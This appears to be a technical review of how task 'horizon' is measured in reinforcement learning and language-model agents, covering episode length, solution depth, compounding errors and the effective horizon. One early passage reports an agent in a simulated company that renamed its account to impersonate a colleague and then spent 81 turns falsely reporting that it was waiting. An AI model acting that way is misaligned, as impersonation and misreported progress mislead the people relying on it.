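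In Carlsmith's account, a model's goals may extend beyond the episode. A model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal can earn the same reward during training as wanting coins only within the ten minutes. Carlsmith also says that the incentivized episode is hard to measure.

Under this definition, the hopping robot's incentivized episode would be at most 200 steps, although training prepared the robot to continue much longer. Because the simulator reset, no action during training had consequences more than 200 steps later. The value estimate at the cut-off did reward the robot for ending in a good position, but Carlsmith excludes influence that comes only from predicted consequences.

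### Steps taken and steps required

The length of a run often reflects the agent's mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple task does not become long because an agent spends 50 actions failing at one part of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates required length from realized length for the same reason, noting that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

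In one reported run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions, but the only changes outside the agent were the new account name and the message.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way for runs to get longer, the *loop*, defined as a repeat of an earlier tool call, with the same inputs, that returns the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve through sequences of tool calls, runs of the language model Qwen3-8B with loops took 10.5 more actions on average than runs without them, and failed more often (85% against 68%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rates were 48% with loops and 12% without.

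Some of these loops come from poor memory. The agents summarised their history to save space, which can lose the record of a completed call. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated its last completed call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. They then trained the model to prefer its own later, non-repeating actions to its looping ones. On 300 test tasks, the average run fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7, while the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. More than two thirds of the original steps were therefore unnecessary for that level of success.

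In pooled data, failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. In the dataset for *ReCast* (2026), failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful runs 17.2. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of two coding agents were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer. But these comparisons mix easy and hard tasks, and hard tasks can cause both failure and long runs.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared the run lengths of 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. The more successful agents tended to read more code before editing and to spend more steps on testing. A long run can therefore reflect a hard task or a careful agent,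 as well as a confused agent.

When longer runs show more confusion, it may be unclear which caused the other. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failed coding runs and found repeated, confused editing in 10.5% of the shortest quarter and 52.9% of the longest. The paper suggests that confusion probably prolonged the runs, but the data are also consistent with the reverse. Training can also make an agent too persistent. On one task in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), an agent trained at a shorter horizon setting succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds of interaction. An agent trained at twice that setting succeeded three times and averaged 23.1 rounds.

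One way to avoid these problems is to count the actions in a reference solution. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) does this for a benchmark in which an AI assistant guides a simulated person through household and workplace tasks. Even on successful tasks, the number of actions taken could be far from the reference. With Claude Fable 5.1, the most successful model, the person took 6.75 times as many actions as the reference when the task involved helping a blind user, but only 1.2 times as many when it involved preventing mistakes. Success rates fell as the reference solutions grew longer, so length was related to difficulty even when wasted steps were not counted.

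A reference solution may be longer than the shortest solution, whose length is the solution depth, d. Its length also doesn't measure how hard each decision is. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) defines horizon as the number of required operations and uses chains of 4, 8 or 16 table operations. In its main experiments, the agent chooses at each stage between the correct next operation and one distractor. A chain of 16 such choices has 65,536 possible sequences, but the environment rejects out-of-order operations, so an agent that switched to the other option after each rejection would finish within 32 calls.

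### How much experience a longer episode requires

An episode of T steps, with A actions available at each step, has A^T possible action sequences. If only one sequence earns a reward and nothing along the way indicates which, an agent may have to try them all, and each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by A. This worst case is a poor predictor of how deep reinforcement learning performs in practice.

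It also assumes that the agent can't reuse what it learns when different sequences lead back to the same states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws a similar contrast for planning. The computation required grows exponentially with the horizon for the planner that Kearns and colleagues studied, but only polynomially (as a fixed power of the horizon) for classical methods that work through every state.

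In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether long tasks are inherently harder to learn. Researchers generally thought so, but recent mathematical guarantees had almost no real dependence on length. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that the assumptions behind those guarantees hid the difficulty. One common assumption caps each reward at 1/T, where T is the episode length, which rules out a single large reward at the end. They conjectured that without such assumptions, the number of episodes an agent needs must grow at least polynomially with T.

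Ruosong Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020. They considered tasks with a finite number of states and actions, and required only that the total reward in an episode lie between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only logarithmically with T. When T goes from 10 to 10,000, a logarithmic factor quadruples, whereas a factor proportional to T grows a thousandfold.

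The result depends on *normalizing* the reward, which means scaling it so that the total for an episode is at most 1. A game that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss needs no scaling. But if a task pays up to 1 at each of 1,000 steps, an error of 0.01 after normalization is 10 points on the original scale. Reducing the error to 0.01 points on the original scale would take about a million times as many episodes, because the error must be a thousand times smaller and the number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the error.

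The result counts episodes rather than steps. A NeurIPS reviewer considered this the fairer comparison, because longer episodes contain more steps. But when an agent has a fixed sample budget, every step uses up part of it. If the agent needs the same number of episodes at T = 10 and T = 10,000, it takes a thousand times as many steps on the longer task. Some of the extra steps are still useful, because the agent can visit the same states repeatedly within one episode and learn more about them.

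The rules must also stay the same from step to step. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives T³ as the correct growth in the standard setting, where the reward at each step can be up to 1 and the rules may change at every step. Normalization removes two of the powers of T, which is a factor of a million for 1,000 steps. The third comes from having to learn new rules at every step, so it disappears if the rules are fixed.

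Later work removed the logarithm as well. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, measure *regret*, the total reward an agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. With S states and A actions, their algorithm keeps regret to about

√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

leaving out constants and logarithms that do not involve T. The first term matches the unavoidable regret in a *contextual bandit*, a task where each episode is a single choice. In the long run, therefore, learning to act over many steps requires hardly more episodes than learning to make one-step choices.

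With 10 states and 2 actions, however, S⁸A³ is 800 million. An agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so the bound guarantees nothing for the first 800 million episodes.

These results concern learning and don't show that long tasks require search at decision time. Zhou and colleagues analyse a setting in which the agent uses its past data to choose a complete policy before each episode, with an action for every state and step. However long the episode, the agent then follows that policy without further planning, so all of its planning is background planning.

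Two invented tasks show how badly T can rank difficulty. The first consists of 1,000 different screens in a fixed order. Each screen has two buttons, one of which gives an immediate reward of 1/1,000, and no choice affects any other. The second is a puzzle that requires 20 presses, each a choice between two buttons. It gives a reward of 1 if every press is correct and no sign of progress before the end.

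| | 1,000 separate choices | 20-step puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 1,000 | 20 |
| Possible sequences | about 10³⁰¹ | 1,048,576 |
| Episodes needed to find the solution | 1 | about 524,000 on average |
| Search depth needed without value estimates | 1 | 20 |

In the first task, a single episode reveals every correct button, because the agent can keep each choice that earned a reward and switch the rest. The puzzle is fifty times shorter but takes about 10 million steps of trial and error. This is consistent with the mathematical results, whose bounds depend on the number of states. Because the puzzle gives no sign of progress, every history of button presses is a separate state, which makes more than two million states. If a light came on at the first wrong press, the agent could correct one press at a time and would need at most 21 episodes.

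Whether search helps on the puzzle depends on how much the puzzle varies between episodes, as in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues. T is 20 in either case, but an agent can store the 20 presses if the puzzle is always the same, while it can gain a great deal from searching in a simulator before it acts if every episode brings a new puzzle.

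## Horizon as the length of the shortest solution

Solution depth, d, is the smallest number of actions that solves a task, however many an agent actually takes.

For a small puzzle, a computer can find d by *breadth-first search*. It lists every position reachable in one move, then every new position reachable in two, and so on, until a solved position appears. In the five-square maze, the first list contains the junction, the second the dead end and the corridor, and the third the exit, so d = 3. The lists can grow exponentially, so larger puzzles need a specialised solver that can rule out shorter solutions without listing every position.

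*Looped Actor* (2026) uses a training set of two million puzzles from Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars and trucks around a crowded 6 × 6 board. Each puzzle's shortest solution takes at most 15 moves. For most office work or web browsing, no solver exists that can find the length of the shortest solution, d, so researchers count the actions in an expert's demonstration instead, which gives only an upper limit on d.

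The value of d also depends on what counts as one action. A Sudoku grid with 45 empty cells has d = 45 if the player fills one cell per turn and d = 15 if the player may fill three, although the puzzle and the reasoning it requires are the same.

### Lengthening a task in depth or in breadth

HORIZON, a benchmark for language-model agents released in April 2026, is based on solution depth. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, who warned against mistaking 50 failed attempts at a simple task for a long task, define the *intrinsic horizon*, H*, as the minimum number of effective actions an optimal policy needs. This is the same quantity as d. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has H* = 8, from the first search to the checkout.

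A second measure, *compositional depth* (s), is the largest number of decision points on any path through the task. A plain sequence of steps has s = 1. An instruction to do B if A holds and C otherwise, then merge the results, has s = 3.

The team lengthens tasks in two ways. *Depth extension* inserts steps that even an optimal agent can't skip. Each extension typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task. *Breadth extension* joins k independent tasks into one:

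H*(combined) = H*₁ + H*₂ + … + H*ₖ + ε.

The overhead ε, which is zero or more, covers actions needed only because the tasks are combined. For example, a robot that has just stacked some cubes may have to check that it didn't knock over a cylinder.

Wang's team ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on these tasks in four domains. As s increased, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks, and even a small extension made robot manipulation much harder. After the drop, the two models performed almost equally badly in every domain except robotics.

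The team also used a language model to classify the causes of failure in more than 3,100 runs. It attributed 72.5% to problems that arise as a run unfolds, such as bad sub-plans, misread instructions and earlier mistakes carried forward, and the other 27.5% to limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures account for most failures on long tasks. But their "planning failures" include cases like sorting a web page by the wrong column, which simulating possible futures would not necessarily prevent.

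These results are plotted against s rather than H*, and in practice s counts extensions. Ten unrelated tasks joined together have s = 10, even though decisions in one task don't affect decisions in the others. Equal values of s in two domains can therefore represent very different amounts of extra work.

Breadth extension raises H* without requiring more foresight. Placing ten copies of the five-square maze end to end raises d from 3 to 30, but the agent with poor value estimates still needs to look only two steps ahead at each junction. It has more chances to make a mistake, and a language-model agent also has more to remember. More foresight becomes necessary when the tasks compete for a resource such as time or money, as they did for the robots that had to visit zones before their deadlines.

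Even a chain of dependent tasks may not require foresight. *R-Horizon* (2025) links existing reasoning problems so that some depend on others. If the second problem uses the answer to the first, the model has to keep that answer, but it can solve the first problem without considering the second.

*UltraHorizon* (2025) lengthens a task by adding hidden rules for an agent to discover through experiments. The average score fell from 34.4 with one rule to 5.62 with five, even though the agents had unlimited exploratory attempts. The paper attributes the fall mainly to the difficulty of sustaining reasoning and memory. However, five unknown rules may also be harder to disentangle than one, which would make individual decisions harder as well as more numerous.

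### Long solutions that follow a simple rule

The Tower of Hanoi has a very long solution that requires no search. The player must move n disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must move again to sit on top of it. The minimum number of moves, M(n), is therefore

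M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves with ten disks and 1,048,575 with twenty. Yet a player can produce it by alternating two kinds of move. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in a fixed circular direction, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

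The million-move tower requires no trials in a simulator, but a new puzzle like the 20-press one from the discussion of episode length can require about a million, even though its solution is much shorter.

The Tower of Hanoi featured in a dispute about reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models on the tower and three other puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the tower didn't prevent the failure. The researchers took these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on how such models reason.

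*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen, attributed the results to flaws in the test. For the largest towers, a complete list of moves was longer than the models could output, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models succeeded on a tower of 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves.

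Output limits don't explain every failure, since the models also failed on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, whose 1,023-move solution would have fit within the limit. But neither printing those moves nor writing a program to generate them requires the model to search for a solution. Printing them mainly tests whether the model can execute many steps without error, and writing the program tests whether it knows the rule.

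The Apple results also show that d can be a poor measure of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had probably seen few examples of the larger river-crossing puzzles in training. *Robotouille* (2025), a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks, reports a similar effect of familiarity. A language-model agent did better on one task than on a simpler one because the harder task shared a cheese-stacking sequence with the single worked example in the agent's prompt.

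Later work continued the argument on both sides. *When extended reasoning fails* reports that models failed on puzzles that breadth-first search solves in under a tenth of a second. It attributes this to a limit on how long a model's attention mechanism can track an exact state, and recommends handing such problems to software tools. The rival explanation is that models can track the state but tend to keep their reasoning short, in which case prompting or training should restore their accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that larger models could execute more turns, and that more step-by-step reasoning let a model complete longer tasks in a single turn.

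Keeping track of a position is also a different skill from judging a move. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) compares AI agents with a human on visual puzzles. In a puzzle with stacks of nuts and bolts, the agent Astra needed 65 changes to the stacks and never broke a finished one, while the human needed 431 changes and 17 restarts. The human did better on another puzzle, where a careless move could use up options needed later. The benchmark has only one human attempt per setting, so these results only suggest that current agents are weaker at judging which options a move preserves.

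### How errors compound

Long solutions are harder to complete even when every step is easy. Suppose an agent chooses correctly with probability p at each of d steps, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the attempt. Then

probability of success = pᵈ.

An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Its chance of success falls to one half at about 69 steps. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same half-life, because the formula is the same with the per-step reliability p in place of γ.

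The consequences of an error matter as much as the error rate. The 37% figure applies only when an error is permanent. If the agent can retry the failed step, it always finishes and needs an average of 101 actions. If each error sends it back to the start, it still always finishes, but needs an average of about 173 actions.

This arithmetic can make search look more useful on long tasks even if each decision requires the same amount of lookahead. Suppose a one-step search raises an agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step:

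| Steps required | Success without search | Success with search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 54 points |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 37 points |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 0.005% | about 0 |

At 100 steps the gain is sixty times as large as at one step, even though the search still looks only one step ahead. At 10,000 steps the gain is close to zero because both versions nearly always fail. Training the policy to 99.9% reliability would produce the same improvement without search.

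Real errors are often not independent. *When extended reasoning fails* reports an accuracy of 78% on puzzles with 10 state transitions, 34% with 30 and under 10% with 50. If the error rate per transition were constant, 78% at 10 would imply 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. The models therefore made more errors per transition on the longer puzzles. One possible reason is that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes once its context contains its own earlier ones, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls *self-conditioning*. The paper also found this effect in realistic agent benchmarks.

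Another reason is that later steps can be unfamiliar. In the table-operation tasks of *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, a small language model trained on chains of four operations completed them perfectly but succeeded on only 25% of chains of eight. Its accuracy on steps after the fourth was 68.8%, even when the earlier steps were correct. The chance of getting four such steps right in a row is 0.688⁴ ≈ 22%, so compounding errors explain the low success rate well. However, the low accuracy per step came from exceeding the chain lengths used in training. Training on the longer chains changed the result.

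### Varying only the number of actions

Compounding also makes long tasks harder to learn, because an untrained policy almost never earns the final reward, as in the 20-press puzzle. *h1* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning with reward only at the end, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with length when training directly at full length. Starting with short problems and gradually lengthening them avoids this growth, and in the model it is equivalent to rewarding every correct step.

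Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tested whether length alone causes problems by varying the number of actions required for success while keeping the decision rules and the structure of the reasoning the same. In Sudoku, each empty cell takes one action, so the number of empty cells sets d. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short summary of the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B. The team also used a four-billion-parameter model, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the tasks also included Rush Hour and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

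Kim's team found that length alone could destabilise training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), another summary, describes steady improvement at the two shortest levels of difficulty and collapse at the next two. One cause is that long successful sequences are rare. Another is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions caused the outcome. If an agent makes 49 correct moves and then one fatal mistake, a training rule that uses only the final outcome makes all 50 moves less likely.

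Two changes stabilised training. The first allowed *macro actions*, which combine several ordinary actions in a single turn. WisPaper reports that letting the model choose how many to combine worked better than fixing the number. The second rewarded subgoals, such as completing one 3 × 3 block of the Sudoku grid. Both changes reduce the number of decisions between rewards.

Models trained on shorter tasks could also solve longer ones. According to WisPaper, a model trained on grids with 20 to 30 empty cells solved grids with 45, but it did not generalize to puzzles that required a solving technique absent from its training. A model could therefore handle many more decisions of a familiar kind and still fail when a puzzle required a single new kind.

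The best training method may also depend on the length of the shortest solution. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained a language model on Sudoku tasks with shortest solutions of 5, 10 and 15 actions. The agent took more and more unnecessary turns as it trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. It stayed close to the shortest solution when trained with the paper's own method, which tests small random changes to the model's weights. However, the agent chose actions more randomly during GRPO training, which could explain some of the extra turns.

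Kim and colleagues tested remedies that change the actions or the rewards, but none that add a search when the agent makes a decision. So the results are good evidence that length makes learning harder, but they don't show that a trained agent needs to look further ahead.

### A combination lock with 4,096 states

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a combination-lock task in which solution depth could grow while each decision remained a choice between two buttons. The states form a line. At each state, the correct button moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong button sends it back to the start. The correct buttons are chosen at random but stay fixed, so the agent has to memorise them. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The team varied the number of states from 256 to 4,096 and used no discounting (γ = 1).

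The agents learned from a fixed dataset, a setting known as *offline* reinforcement learning. Both used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the value of each action. They differed in the target for that prediction. The one-step target uses a single observed reward and the network's own estimate for the next state:

r₀ + max Q(s₁, a).

The 64-step target uses 64 observed rewards before it relies on an estimate:

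r₀ + r₁ + … + r₆₃ + max Q(s₆₄, a).

With one-step targets, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 successive estimates to reach the start of the longest lock. With 64-step targets, it passes through about 64. Each estimate includes the error in the one after it. If every estimate adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error at the start is about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets.

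The agent's value estimates also need to be most accurate at the start. A wrong press there leaves the agent where it was and adds only one step, so the values of the two buttons differ by 1, although both are around −4,096. An error that affects both estimates equally doesn't change the agent's choice, but if the two errors differ by more than 1, the agent can choose the wrong button. Near the goal, a wrong press adds thousands of steps, so the correct button is much easier to identify.

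The one-step agent's success rate fell faster than the 64-step agent's as the lock grew. Both agents fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all. Changing the learning rule, without any search, recovered much of the performance lost on longer locks.

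The one-step agent's data covered every state and button equally, while the 64-step agent's data consisted of runs of 64 correct or 64 incorrect presses. Park's team gave each agent the data that suited it best, because the one-step agent did worse on the long runs and the 64-step agent couldn't use single steps. The results therefore compare the best performance of each method rather than their performance on identical data.

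Search would help a badly trained agent on this task, and one step of lookahead at every state would be enough, whether the solution took 256 presses or 4,096. With a simulator, the agent could try both buttons and avoid the one that leads back to the start.

Park and colleagues then tested four standard methods on simulated robots. One task was to move eight cubes into a target arrangement, and another was to steer a humanoid through a giant maze. Two more used a robot arm to play Lights Out on boards of 4 × 5 and 4 × 6 buttons, where pressing a button switches it and its neighbours on or off. The methods either failed on these tasks or levelled off well below full success, even with a billion steps of data. Using a network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the largest size in the main tests, did not fix this.

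The team tried multi-step targets, which shorten the chain of value estimates, as in the lock, and a two-level policy, which shortens the distance the policy has to cover. In the two-level policy, one network proposes a subgoal 25 or 50 steps away, and another chooses the movements to reach it. SHARSA, the team's own method, uses both. The table gives success rates in per cent with a billion steps of data. The maze figures are from after one million training updates, and the others are from near the end of training, at about five million.

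| Method | Eight cubes | Lights Out 4 × 5 | Lights Out 4 × 6 | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC (standard) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| SAC+BC with multi-step targets | 0 | 71 | 36 | 82 |
| Two-level imitation | 27 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 48 |

The first two rows are the clearest comparison because both agents have networks of the same size, act directly from a policy, and differ mainly in the number of observed rewards in the training target. In the maze, the multi-step target raised success from 5% to 82%. On the smaller Lights Out board, the standard agent usually reached one of the five test goals and never the other four, while the multi-step agent reached all five at least half the time.

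Multi-step targets didn't improve results on the cube tasks, where only the methods with two-level policies had any success. Before it acts, SHARSA generates 32 possible subgoals and picks the one with the highest estimated value. But it doesn't simulate what would happen on the way to any of them, so this isn't decision-time search in the sense used here. Park's team did not test methods that learn a model of the environment, so the results don't show whether search would have helped more.

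The robot tasks don't isolate length as cleanly as the lock does. The standard methods generally did well on easier versions with two cubes or a 4 × 4 board, which the team describes as shorter-horizon tasks. But these versions also have far fewer possible arrangements. A 4 × 4 board has 65,536 patterns of lights, compared with about 16.8 million for a 4 × 6 board. Some of the difficulty of the harder versions could come from the number of arrangements rather than the number of steps.

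### When shorter segments lose information

Shortening the horizon during training can also make the correct action impossible to learn. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove this in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* for learners that see only segments of longer episodes, each of a fixed length H (not the intrinsic horizon H*). They construct three small tasks in which such a learner can fail even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

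In one task, the agent chooses left or right at the start and then follows a corridor with no further choices. The reward at the end is 1 for left and 0 for right. If the training segments begin after the choice and stop before the reward, they look the same for both actions, so the agent cannot learn from them to prefer left.

In another example, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 at each of H + 1 steps but triggers a penalty at the end that is larger than the total of those rewards. With H = 9 and a penalty of 100, an agent that is always greedy ends with 10 − 100 = −90, while a patient agent ends with 0. A learner that adds up rewards only within the segment will choose the greedy action every time, because it is solving a different problem from the one its designers intended.

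The remaining task has two separate corridors that look alike in the learner's state representation. The states that would distinguish them lie beyond the end of every segment.

Nidadala and Guthi call a problem *H-sufficient* if any policy that produces the same observable segments as the best policy also earns the same total reward. When a problem isn't H-sufficient, a learner restricted to those segments can't reliably tell the best policy from a worse one, even with more segments of the same kind or a larger network.

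The proof doesn't contradict the lock experiment. A 64-step target ends with a value estimate for the state that follows, so information about later rewards can pass from one segment to the next. The greedy learner in the proof has no such estimate and treats everything after the segment as worth nothing. Park and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness of multi-step targets, which rely on the behaviour within each recorded segment being close to optimal. If an agent in the data takes a long detour, the target reflects the extra steps even when a shorter route exists.

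Macro actions also avoid the problem in the proof, as long as training still uses the outcome of the whole task. Filling three Sudoku cells in one turn reduces the number of decisions, and the finished grid can still be checked for correctness. Subgoal rewards are riskier, because a block of nine cells can contain every digit once and still conflict with the rest of the grid.

Search at decision time can't supply information missing from the data. In the corridor task, a planner with a model learned only from the cropped segments would predict the same future for left and right, however many steps it simulated. A planner with an accurate simulator could find the reward only by simulating to the end of the corridor or by using value estimates that already reflected the reward.

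## Horizon as the lookahead needed to choose correctly

The lookahead depth an agent needs, k, depends on the task and on how the agent scores the states where its search stops. At the junction of the five-square maze, the agent with poor value estimates has to search two steps ahead. So does an agent that scores every square as 0, because the reward is two steps away. An agent with exact values needs to search only one step ahead.

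One step of lookahead is also enough for an agent that scores each square by the average return of a random walk starting there. With γ = 0.9, that average is 0.71 for the corridor and 0.42 for the dead end. Both are well below the values under perfect play, 1 and 0.81, but the corridor still scores higher, so the agent chooses correctly.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that random play ranks actions correctly in many standard benchmarks. They wanted to explain why deep reinforcement learning, which explores mostly at random, solves some tasks quickly and fails on others. In the worst case, an agent with A actions and episodes of T steps has to try about half of the A^T possible action sequences. They instead measured difficulty by the *effective horizon*, which they derived from a simple algorithm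 they could analyse exactly.

### The GORP algorithm

The algorithm is called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It applies to deterministic tasks, where the same actions always have the same results, and it has two settings: a search depth k and a number of random rollouts m. Beginning with time step i = 1, GORP

1. lists all A^k sequences of k actions;
2. plays m episodes for each sequence, repeating the actions already chosen for steps 1 to i − 1, then taking the k listed actions, then acting at random until the episode ends;
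3. averages the rewards from step i onwards over those m episodes, which gives the sequence its score;
4. keeps the first action of the best sequence as its permanent choice for step i;
5. moves to step i + 1 and repeats, until it has chosen all T actions.

The procedure resembles a planner's search, but GORP doesn't need a simulator that can start from any state, because it returns to step i by replaying its earlier choices in an ordinary episode. When it finishes, it has a fixed list of T actions and no longer searches.

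GORP makes T choices, tries A^k sequences for each, and plays m episodes of T steps per sequence. The total is T²A^k·m steps of experience. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, the rollouts can move into the exponent:

T²A^k·m = T²A^(k + log_A m).

For each depth k, let m_k be the smallest number of rollouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, or infinity if no number is enough. The effective horizon is

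H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

and GORP's cost with the best settings is T²A^H. For example, a task with four actions that needs k = 2 and m = 64 has H = 2 + 3 = 5, because 64 = 4³. Extra depth and extra rollouts both cost experience, and H counts them in the same unit.

### When random play ranks actions correctly

The depth that GORP needs depends on a property that Laidlaw's team calls *k-QVI-solvable*, where QVI stands for Q-value iteration. Let Q¹(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and then acting at random. Each round of value iteration replaces one random action with the best available one:

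Qⁱ⁺¹(s, a) = r + max Qⁱ(s′, a′).

The paper mostly uses γ = 1, so Qᵏ is the undiscounted score from searching k steps exhaustively and then playing at random. A task is k-QVI-solvable if always choosing an action with the highest Qᵏ is optimal, however the agent breaks ties.

Suppose a task lasts three steps and has two buttons. Pressing the left button first gives a reward of 0.75 immediately and nothing afterwards. Pressing the right button first gives nothing at that step, but one of the four ways to continue gives a reward of 1 at the end. The right button is better, but its score is only 0.25 under Q¹ and 0.5 under Q². Its score first exceeds the left button's 0.75 under Q³, where it is 1, so k = 3. Laidlaw and colleagues use a longer version of this example to prove that k can be as large as T.

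Without the 0.75 reward, k would be 1, because the right button would have a positive average and the left button an average of zero. Any task whose only reward is 1 for reaching a goal also has k = 1, as long as random play can take every action. This is because an action then has a positive average exactly when the goal can still be reached after it.

A depth of 1 does not make such a task easy. The 20-press puzzle has k = 1 by this definition, but after a correct first press, random play succeeds only once in 524,288 attempts. GORP would need a very large number of rollouts to detect the difference between the buttons, and H accounts for that number.

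If no reward is negative, the number of rollouts needed is at most

m = 6 ln(2TA^k) · (Qᵏ · V*/Δ²),

where V* is the value under optimal play, Δ is the gap between the best action's score and the next best, and the bracket takes its largest value along an optimal path. Halving the gap while the other quantities stay the same quadruples this number.

### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

The paper compares three ways to reward the same sequence of correct actions. Suppose an agent must make ten presses, choosing between two buttons each time.

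With *sparse* rewards, only the one fully correct sequence earns a reward of 1. GORP can try all 512 sequences of nine presses and choose the last press at random (k = 9, m = 1), which finds the reward half the time. Shallower searches need more rollouts for each sequence, so they reduce the total number of rollouts by almost nothing. H is therefore about 9, nearly as long as the episode.

With *dense* rewards, the agent receives a reward of 1 immediately after each correct press, until its first mistake ends the rewards. A rollout that starts with the correct button returns at least 1, and one that starts with the wrong button returns 0. One rollout per button is enough to choose correctly at every step, so k = 1, m = 1 and H = 1.

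With *delayed* rewards, the agent earns the same amounts but receives the total only at the end of the episode. GORP's rollouts always run to the end, so they include this total. At every step, a rollout that begins with the correct button still earns at least 1 more than one that begins with the wrong button, so H is still 1 even though the agent waits ten steps for any reward.

A search that ignores everything after its last step would miss the delayed reward. The *effective planning window*, W, is the number of steps such a search needs. It is defined like k, except that Q¹ is only the immediate reward, with no random play afterwards. States at the end of the search therefore score 0, as in the sparse-sampling planner of Kearns and colleagues.

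| Ten presses, two buttons | Sparse | Dense | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode length T | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning window W | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Depth k, scored by random play | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective horizon H | about 9 | 1 | 1 |
| GORP's cost in steps | about 51,000 | 200 | 200 |

Delay does no harm here because a mistake ends all future rewards, which makes the correct button stand out in every rollout. Random rollouts do much worse when later rewards are unrelated to the current choice. In the task with 1,000 separate screens from the discussion of episode length, each press affects only its own reward, so W = 1. But a rollout also adds up the results of up to 999 random presses on later screens. GORP would need roughly 3,700 rollouts per button to average out this noise, which makes H about 13. Hilton's team had the same problem in their digit-labelling experiment.

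The two measures can differ widely in a real game. The first 50 decisions of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, have a planning window of 44 and an effective horizon of at most 8.1. PPO and deep Q-learning both master this part of the game in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula based on T gives more than 10²⁵ steps.

### The test on 155 environments

To test the measure, Laidlaw's team needed complete descriptions of realistic tasks. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 67 environments from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games), and 33 gridworlds from the MiniGrid collection. For each one, a program tried every action in every reachable state, up to 100 million states, and recorded the result. To keep the number of states manageable, the team cut episodes off after 10 to 200 steps and, in most of the Atari games, held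 each action for 30 frames, or half a second.

With these tables, the team could calculate the random policy's values exactly and check whether acting greedily on them was optimal. It was in 104 of the 155 environments. The team then trained PPO for up to five million steps on each one:

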